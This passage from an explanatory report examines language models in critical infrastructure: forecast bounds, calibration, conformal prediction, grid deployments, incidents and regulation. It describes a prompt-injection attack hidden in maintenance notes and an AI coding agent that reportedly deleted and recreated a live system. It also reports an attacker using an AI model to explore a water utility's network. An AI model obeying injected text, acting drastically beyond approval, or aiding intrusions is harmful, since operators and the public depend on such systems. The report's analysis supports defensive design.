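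An explainer describes the system's state to an operator, for example by summarising alarms. No competitive ratio or error bound applies to a summary. If a water main bursts, the model attributes the low-pressure alarm to a faulty sensor, and the operator silences the alarm, then the model has affected the plant without being connected to it. A safety filter can still block a dangerous command from the operator, unless manual control bypasses the filter, but it cannot make the operator respond to the burst.

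One safeguard is to link every claim to its source, so that the operator can check it before acting. Sánchez (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, 2026) argues for such links after testing six flagship models on 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents. The models answered 83 to 89 percent of the questions correctly when given only the relevant documents, but 68 to 81 percent when those documents were among many others. The test is small, and an audit found that several of its conclusions depend on the grading program. Links also do not reveal a relevant document that the model never opened.

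### Forecasting an outage from maintenance notes

Suppose a server fails, and a scheduler can either let its jobs wait for the repair or move them to another site. Waiting costs 1 unit a minute, and moving costs 60 units once. Nobody knows how long the repair will take, so this is ski rental with a price of 60. A language model reads the technicians' notes and forecasts the length of the outage. With λ = 0.5, the system works as follows:

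1. The model returns a whole number of minutes or the word "unknown".
2. A short program accepts whole numbers from 1 to 10,080, the number of minutes in a week. It treats anything else as no forecast.
3. If no valid forecast has arrived by the start of minute 30, the scheduler falls back on the break-even rule and moves the jobs at the start of minute 60.
4. If the forecast is 60 minutes or more, the scheduler moves the jobs at the start of minute 30. If it is shorter, the scheduler waits until the start of minute 120.

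Now suppose a note reads "back in 3", the technician means three hours, and the model returns 3. The program cannot reject this answer, because some repairs do take three minutes. For an outage of 180 minutes, the possible results are:

| Forecast | Jobs move at the start of | Total cost | Ratio to the optimum of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 minutes | minute 30 | 89 | 1.48 |
| None | minute 60 | 119 | 1.98 |
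| 3 minutes | minute 120 | 179 | 2.98 |

The wrong forecast raises the cost, which still stays within the bound of 3. By the earlier formula for the average ratio, the model improves on the classical bound of 2 only if its forecasts fall on the wrong side of 60 minutes in fewer than a third of outages.

The guarantee assumes that moving the jobs costs 60 units. If the model also estimated this cost from the notes, the bound would no longer hold. The bound would also fail if the model had a tool for moving jobs, because the model could send them back and forth, adding 60 units each time. The bound covers only this decision, not the effect on the site that receives the jobs.

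### Confidence and correctness

An operator may want to rely more on the forecast when the model is confident. This is safe if the model's confidence can move λ only between 0.5 and 1, because the ratio is then at most 3. If λ could fall to zero, a confident mistake could make the ratio arbitrarily large. Whether the adjustment improves average performance depends on how well the model's confidence predicts that its forecast is correct.

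A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, but the probability of a text is not the probability that it is correct. For example, "three hours" and "180 minutes" are the same answer, but the model splits the probability of that answer between them. Another way to judge whether an answer is reliable is to sample several answers and measure how far they agree in meaning. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

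The simplest method is to ask the model for the probability that its answer is correct. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 200 multiple-choice questions and 15 models, which newer ones have since replaced. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing among four options while always stating 25 percent gives an expected score of 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and five of the 15 scored worse than the guessing baseline, the worst at 0.367.

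Models can state the same confidence but differ in accuracy. In a chart-reading test by Sánchez, two models each stated about 98 percent confidence on average, but one was right 97 percent of the time and the other 84 percent.

Models are sometimes even more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on inferring an author's age from a text. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. A person who reviews only the low-confidence answers could then be checking the wrong ones. The study covered a single narrow task, so an operator has to measure how confidence relates to correctness on their own task.

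Token probabilities may be a better signal than a model's stated confidence where they are available. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.29 to 0.58 higher for stated confidence than for token probabilities on a ten-choice test. The models compared were weak, with accuracies of 16 to 29 percent. Companies that offer models over the internet often do not provide token probabilities.

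### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the model's own confidence with a range based on its past errors. Suppose an operator has the model's forecasts and the actual lengths for 99 past outages. The operator sorts the 99 errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 40 minutes. For a new forecast of 110 minutes, the range is 70 to 150 minutes. Ranges built this way contain the true length with a probability of at least 90 percent however bad the model is, though a worse model produces wider ranges.

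The proof assumes that the new outage and the past ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of occurrence is equally likely. It also guarantees coverage only on average over all outages. If 5 percent of outages come from storms, ranges that contain 95 percent of the other outages and none of the storm outages still contain 90 percent of all outages. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a proof that no method can guarantee exact coverage for each kind of case without assumptions about the data.

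Coverage does not limit cost, either. In the outage example, the range of 70 to 150 minutes lies entirely above 60, so a scheduler that relies on it would move the jobs at once. If the outage ends within the first minute, the scheduler's cost is 60 times the optimum. Even if the range is right in 90 percent of such cases, the average ratio of cost to optimum can reach 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 60 = 6.9. With λ = 0.5, the average is at most 0.9 · 1.5 + 0.1 · 3 = 1.65. Zhao and colleagues found no general method for bounding cost from coverage.

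Exchangeability can fail even when the questions and the trained model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answers, and quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at temperature 1, and calibration at that temperature produces a rule that keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The rule now drops the third answer, even when it is correct.

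In one test, Doula and Mühlhäuser ran eight small models on a hard multiple-choice benchmark with a target coverage of 90 percent. Coverage averaged 90.2 percent when the settings in use matched those at calibration, but 63.9 percent when they differed, with a worst case of 50.8 percent. The effect of a mismatch varied widely between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target.

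One remedy is to calibrate separately under each combination of settings that may occur and use the most cautious threshold. The guarantee then holds for every combination included in the calibration, but not for any other, and the model returns more candidate answers. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses a change in the questions by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new prompt. This does not help when only the temperature changes, because the prompts stay the same.

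### Hidden instructions, varying answers and new versions

Maintenance notes may include text from outsiders, such as a customer's message or a file name. An attacker can hide an instruction there that makes the model answer 1 whatever the rest of the notes contain. In the outage example, the attacker then controls only the forecast, so each outage still costs less than three times the optimum. But the attacker can cause the worst error every time, and the error rate measured on past notes no longer applies. If the model can use tools, the attacker may gain control of those too. Zhao and colleagues recommend treating such text as untrusted data, isolating the tools and validating the output.

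Even without an attack, a model given the same notes can forecast 50 minutes on one run and 70 on the next. The robustness bound covers both forecasts. An error rate measured on one set of runs is only an estimate, and it applies only to the model version that produced them. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that an update can change the quality of a model's answers and their calibration, and that people may overtrust a precise confidence figure even when such figures are accurate on average.

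An operator can keep using a fixed version, or test each new one before relying on it. The length of the test depends on λ. With λ = 0.5, the forecasts have to be wrong less than a third of the time to improve on the classical average bound, and eight independent forecasts without an error are enough to show this with 95 percent confidence. With λ = 0.1, the test takes 32 error-free forecasts.

A model's output can also return as input. If the scheduler writes the model's estimate, "expected back in 3 minutes", into the notes, the model may later treat it as a technician's estimate. Labelling machine-written entries lets a program remove them before the model reads the notes.

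### A theorem that assumes an accurate model

Some algorithms with predictions have no bound for arbitrary advice, and their proofs assume a predictor that is usually right. Nagawanshi, Panthangi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Moment Estimation on Time-Decay Models*, study a program that monitors a stream of data, such as network traffic, with too little memory to count every address. If x_i is the number of times address i has appeared recently, the program estimates

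x_1^p + x_2^p + … + x_n^p,

which is large when a few addresses dominate the traffic.

An oracle that identifies the most frequent addresses reduces the growth of the required memory from n^(1 − 2/p) to n^(1/2 − 1/p). For p = 3 and n = 1,000,000 possible addresses, these terms are 100 and 10, ignoring other factors. Because old data expire, the oracle has to identify the addresses that are frequent between any given moment and the end of the stream. The proof assumes that the oracle is always right, or is right with a known probability, independently for each address.

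Nagawanshi and colleagues then used language models as the oracle. They gave ChatGPT and Gemini the first 100,000 entries of a traffic recording and asked for the 26 addresses that would appear most often later. Both models returned the same list, which shared 10 addresses with the list from Count-Sketch, a classical method for finding frequent items. With either list, the estimates were much closer to the truth than without an oracle.

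In the experiment, a language model's list helped on one recording, but this does not show that the model meets the proof's assumption on other streams. If the model gets a pattern wrong, its errors are unlikely to be independent. Zhao and colleagues found no work that proves such an assumption for any particular language model. Since Count-Sketch also improved the estimates, an operator might not need a language model for this task.

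### Recent designs

Several recent designs keep language models away from final decisions. In *Assured Autonomy*, a self-described conceptual paper that first appeared in December 2025, Dai and colleagues propose giving a system more autonomy only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, a planned response and someone responsible for acting on it. They also favour generative models that always produce the same output from a given starting point. This makes errors easier to reproduce and trace, but the output can still be wrong.

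In a research agenda published in October 2026, Zheng and colleagues propose a written contract for each connection between a learned component and the rest of the system. The contract specifies each value's units, how long it is valid, its uncertainty and its source. When the contract's assumptions fail, the component should return "unknown". In the outage example, that output would trigger the break-even rule. But a model can return a number when it should return "unknown", so the bound cannot depend on the model detecting these failures.

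Grosvenor and colleagues described GURU in November 2026 and reported measurements of it. Its language models translate an engineer's request into structured records and help people review evidence. Other learned components propose actions, a rules engine can veto those actions, and validated physical simulations or algorithms make the final decision.

In airflow simulations of new aircraft shapes, GURU raised the share of runs that converged to a solution from under 1 percent to 74 percent, over 100 cases. The company also removed the rules engine from an earlier version and tested it on 312 aircraft surfaces. A measure of how well the simulation grid captured the thin layer of air along the surface fell from 98 to 85 percent. Removing either of two learned parts reduced it more, by 18 and 23 points. These tests measured simulation quality, not how reliably the rules engine blocks dangerous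 actions.

Another test compared five methods for assessing collision risk in orbit. A specialised learned model combined with validated orbit calculations scored higher than fine-tuned language models, so excluding language models from this task did not reduce accuracy.

GURU's reactor control is still largely a design. The rules engine is meant to reject any command that would push the predicted fuel temperature or reactivity (a measure of how fast the chain reaction grows) past its limit.

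The translation step remains a weak point in such a design. If an engineer asks for a simulation at Mach 0.6 and the language model writes 0.8, the rules engine could accept the value because it has a valid unit and lies within a plausible range. The validated simulation would then give correct results for Mach 0.8 instead of Mach 0.6.

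## Foundation models in critical infrastructure: deployments and rules

At the end of 2026, infrastructure operators use language models mainly to read documents and advise staff. Published cases of a large model acting without approval come mostly from cloud computing and self-driving cars.

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies described where AI models are used in industrial networks. They used the Purdue model, a standard map of these networks that runs from level 0 (sensors and valves) to levels 4 and 5 (business systems). Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models are typically found at levels 4 and 5, where they sometimes work on data exported from the plant.

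### Reading applications and outage requests

PJM, the largest US grid operator, uses a tool called HyperQ, deployed with Google's Tapestry project, to review applications to connect new power plants. It checks, for example, whether applicants have shown that they control the land, and flags possible gaps for staff. A mistake at this stage can delay a project but cannot overload a line. PJM's strategy chief describes the tool in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) and rules out autonomous operation of the grid. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that Duke Energy has also had success with AI in parts of the connection process.

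The most detailed account of a working system comes from CAISO, the California grid operator. Before a company takes a line or generator out of service for maintenance, CAISO must check that the rest of the grid can handle the outage, both in California and in much of the western US. More than 700 new requests arrive each day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time, according to Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built CAISO's system, Genie.

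Genie divides the work among several agents:

- One reviews the next day's requests every night, compares them with past outages and flags anomalies.
- One answers questions about operating procedures and cites the documents it used.
- One monitors critical outages and warns staff when conditions change.

CAISO describes the 2025 pilot of the AI system as a way to coordinate planned maintenance better. During the pilot, staff tested each agent separately because, as an OATI executive told Latitude Media, AI systems can hallucinate. The system is now in daily use. Staff see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

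Genie analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, or about one second each, whereas staff spend an average of about three and a half minutes on a request. Staff still review the requests, so this difference does not measure the time saved. In 2025 CAISO was still working out how long a review took without AI, and Khuhro's account does not compare total review time before and after Genie was introduced.

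Khuhro also gives no figure for how many problems the agents miss. At a 2026 conference, when someone asked about missed events, the panel recommended comparing the agents with classical methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. That defence is weaker if staff rely on the agents' flags. If five requests a night would cause problems and the agents flag four, a reviewer who reads only flagged requests misses one every night.

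### Advice in the control room

Several research groups are building tools that explain alarms or suggest responses. EPRI (2026), the US power industry's research institute, offers a public demonstration of a language model that summarises alarms for control-room staff. An early online version covered one substation. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents eGridGPT, a US national laboratory's system that combines a language model with grid simulations. Its intended uses include sorting through 1,000 alarms an hour. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Energy Department is funding tools to support operators in real time.

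CISA advises operators to compare a tool's false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a model checks a pump every hour, a fault is present in one hour out of 1,000, and the model detects 99 percent of faults but raises a false alarm in 1 percent of normal hours. In 100,000 hours it raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. About ten out of eleven alarms are false even though the model is 99 percent accurate, and staff may start to ignore them.

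Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another US research centre, checks the advice itself. Its researchers found that language models invent types of grid data and sometimes answer in the wrong query language. In the laboratory's design, as Khuhro describes it, an agent looks for overloaded lines, considers a remedy and then runs a conventional contingency analysis to test whether the grid would still withstand the loss of a component. A bad suggestion can then fail the test before an operator acts on it, but an unsafe one may pass if the analysis uses an outdated record of which lines are in service.

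### Forecasts and dispatch

Power companies also report financial gains from AI, though not always from language models. NextEra, a large US power company, attributes $20 million in savings to AI that helps decide which power plants to run (Larson, 2026, *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*).

The same article lists a benefit of up to $100,000 an hour from better forecasting at Santee Cooper, a power and water utility in South Carolina. However, the announcement from Google Cloud (2026) gives that figure as the most a one-degree temperature error can cost on the coldest winter day, when the utility has to buy extra electricity at short notice. Google supplies the forecasting model, and its announcement says that a better forecast "could save millions of dollars a year", so this benefit is expected, not measured. Santee Cooper's finance chief told Utility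 Dive that the utility wants to automate routine work but not accountability or risk management.

There is little evidence from nuclear plants. *AI in nuclear operations* (Martin and Tylecote, 2026), a sponsored article, describes the industry's results so far as "mixed".

In January 2026, an attacker broke into the office network of a water utility serving the Monterrey area in Mexico and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. According to Dragos, the security company that disclosed the incident, Claude helped the attacker identify a gateway to industrial equipment and a platform for managing that equipment. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) cites the incident as an example of how AI can supply expertise that an attacker lacks. A water utility therefore has to plan for attackers who use AI, even if it doesn't use AI itself.

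### When an AI agent changed a cloud service

In December 2025, a change made by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, contributed to an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make changes without oversight, and the resulting outage lasted 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as a human operator, and no second person had to review its changes. The Financial Times report relied on four unnamed sources, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

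Amazon disputes the explanation. It attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim of a second such AWS outage.

A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default requests authorisation before acting, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Gizmodo replied that although a person could have made the same error, an AI agent made it in this case.

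The two accounts are compatible, because the agent chose a drastic action and its permissions allowed it. Like a safety filter, permissions block every action outside a fixed list, whatever the agent decides. A worst-case analysis would have assumed that the agent might delete anything its role allowed, and the engineers could then have narrowed the role. Asking for authorisation is a weaker protection if an engineer can turn it off.

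Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial interest in how people explain the incident.

Larger outages have had more ordinary causes. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems.

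AI may also have contributed indirectly to US outages in November 2026 that locked people out of bank accounts and kept them from boarding flights. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that banks and the National Security Agency blamed the outages on rushed fixes for security flaws that AI had found. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, considers the outages probably unconnected. If the banks are right, even an operator with no AI in its systems has to install fixes faster than it can test them.

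### Separate checks in self-driving cars

Driving is the most developed case of a large model acting in the physical world, because no human can approve each manoeuvre in time. Waymo has described a system in which a large learned model generates the car's path and a separate onboard layer checks it.

Nvidia pairs Alpamayo, a model that plans a path and explains it in words, with a classical driving system. Chief executive Jensen Huang said in January 2026 that an evaluator lets Alpamayo drive in situations it can handle with confidence and otherwise hands control to the classical system.

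Nvidia's design resembles the Simplex architecture, but its switch depends on confidence, which cannot support a worst-case proof. In either company's design, the checker cannot catch perception errors if it relies on the same learned perception as the planner. If that perception misses a pedestrian, the checker will approve a path through the pedestrian.

Crash statistics measure the whole service, including its choice of roads and its remote staff, so they do not show how many dangerous paths such a check lets through. They also take a long time to collect. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower. A major software update during that time makes the earlier miles less relevant.

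An outside laboratory could test the checker directly by giving it faulty plans and counting how many it accepts, much as Bansal and colleagues did in simulation for their own design. The laboratory would not need to know how the planner works.

### The joint guidance on operational technology

The most specific official advice on language models in plants is the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", where safety means physical safety. Their reason is that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

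The advice does not rule out a model that summarises alarms or suggests a maintenance date. But the agencies warn that false information can lead an operator to create unsafe conditions, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. They suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine.

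For AI that controls equipment, the guidance includes several recommendations:

- Operators should limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices.
- Every process that uses AI should have a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control.
- Operators should set thresholds for that switch in advance.
- Plants should send data out to the AI system instead of giving it permanent access to the plant's network.
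- Contracts with suppliers should let the operator disable AI features.

The agencies recommend a fallback but do not ask operators to prove that it works. They suggest reverting to it when the AI's outputs fall below performance and safety thresholds, but they give no method for calculating those thresholds. An operator could follow the guidance by basing a threshold on average accuracy and still have no worst-case guarantee.

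The guidance is voluntary. BP and several security companies, including Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to it. Some contributors sell the kind of monitoring it recommends, so that advice deserves scrutiny, but engineering reasons alone establish the need for a fallback.

### What the EU and New York require

The EU's AI Act, which is binding, classifies an AI system as high-risk if its developer intends it as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component protects people or equipment but is not needed for the infrastructure to function. The Act's examples include systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in data centres. A tool that only sorts applications would probably fall outside this definition.

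The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it and stop it safely. Backup plans are one permitted way to achieve robustness, so the Act does not always require an independent fallback, and it does not require a proved bound.

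The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies within 60 days, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The regulator's concerns include hallucinations, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". It will compare the policies with accepted governance frameworks, but the order does not require utilities to have a fallback in case an AI system fails. The order defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards human-defined objectives, so the lists may include simple demand forecasts as well as language models.

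### Aviation, nuclear power and functional safety

Aviation authorities have published more about how to assess learned components than about which ones they would approve. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued concept papers, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap in 2024. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint process standard for AI in aircraft.

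According to Grosvenor and colleagues, these documents and the research on run time assurance all place a learned component behind an independent monitor, keep it within hard limits, and have a person supervise it. Human controllers likewise remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart in an airspace management system that the FAA introduced in September 2026.

In nuclear power, a 2024 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looked for gaps in existing rules. Grosvenor and colleagues report that the study expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. It also lists distribution shift and rare inputs among the ways AI can fail. The NRC's 2026 proposed rule for very small reactors anticipates autonomous operation. A conventional controller can also run a reactor autonomously, so the proposal does not by itself give a language model any authority.

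Grosvenor and colleagues write in their abstract that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires" a design like their company's product. They later acknowledge that the guidance documents range from concept papers to a proposed rule and do not form a single certification system. Citing these documents does not show that a regulator would certify the product.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, in 2024. It covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The second is the principle behind Simplex. A technical report contains no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot certify a product against it.

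The table compares the rules and guidance. The entries for aviation and nuclear power follow Grosvenor and colleagues.

| Rule or guidance | Legal force | Proved bound | Independent check or fallback | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on operational technology | Voluntary | No | Recommended | Approval or intervention recommended for active control |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding, with duties phased in | No | One option for robustness | Must be able to oversee and stop the system |
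| New York order | Binding on utilities | No | No | None specified |
| EASA, FAA and SAE/EUROCAE documents | Guidance, a roadmap and a draft standard | Hard limits on the component | Independent monitor | Supervision |
| NRC study and proposed rule | Not yet binding | No | Physics-based models in safety roles | Autonomous operation anticipated for very small reactors |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No requirements | No | Described | None required |

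None of the binding rules in the table requires a worst-case guarantee like those a Simplex monitor or a competitive ratio provides. An operator can comply with them by documenting the system and putting a competent person in charge of it. Other safety rules may still apply to the equipment, whatever controls it.

### The dispute over pace

Grid operators who favour faster adoption point to their growing workload. CAISO's staff must check hundreds of requests every day, and PJM needs to connect new power plants quickly to meet demand, much of it from AI data centres. At PJM's October 2026 summit, speakers discussed how to balance risk and value without compromising reliability. Khan concludes that caution must not prevent action.

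Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (Lee, 2026) that AI adoption is outpacing security monitoring. He writes that AI is moving from supporting roles into the control loop in plants and grids, and that some companies are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. He also says pressure from boards and investors is shortening the time for testing.

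Lee describes two scenarios. In one, an AI supplier fails during a market downturn and its product disappears overnight, so the operator has to run the plant without it. In the other, something goes wrong and nobody can find the cause because the plant kept too few records. He recommends listing every dependence on AI and keeping the ability to operate without it. Many organisations have not confirmed that they can operate without AI for long.

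The second concern has some independent support. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) says that most utilities could not establish afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it did and why. Wilden reports that uneven or unauditable outputs are already limiting wider use, which suggests that some utilities are slowing adoption for the reason Lee gives.

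Lee's own figures are less direct evidence. Dragos found that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring contained ransomware attacks in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 days across the industry. The comparison does not involve AI, and organisations that pay for such monitoring may also have larger security teams. Lee also does not say how many plants have AI in the control loop.

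Sources on both sides have commercial interests. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks. OATI and Google sell AI tools to grid operators, and much of the evidence that these tools help comes from the two companies or their events. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, asks Congress and the administration for stronger basic security and more AI-based defences in plants. PJM and CAISO do not sell AI, but they chose these suppliers and have reason to present the choice as a success.

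The security companies that Alspach interviewed also see benefits in AI. One executive says that a town may depend on equipment with only a dozen units in existence, and that AI makes it affordable to write protections for it. The experts want plant staff to have a larger say in how AI is used, because interrupting a physical process to fix a security weakness has its own consequences.

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what the model is allowed to do. PJM rules out autonomous operation, and Lee's main concern is AI that controls equipment. If HyperQ overlooks a missing land document, staff can correct the mistake later, so waiting years for a proof would probably do more harm than the errors. There may be no time to correct an agent that opens the wrong valve, so the fallback has to be ready before the agent starts work.

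Neither side can yet say how many systems of each kind are in use. The New York inventories, which were due in mid-November 2026, should provide a count for that state if the regulator publishes them and utilities state what each system is allowed to do.
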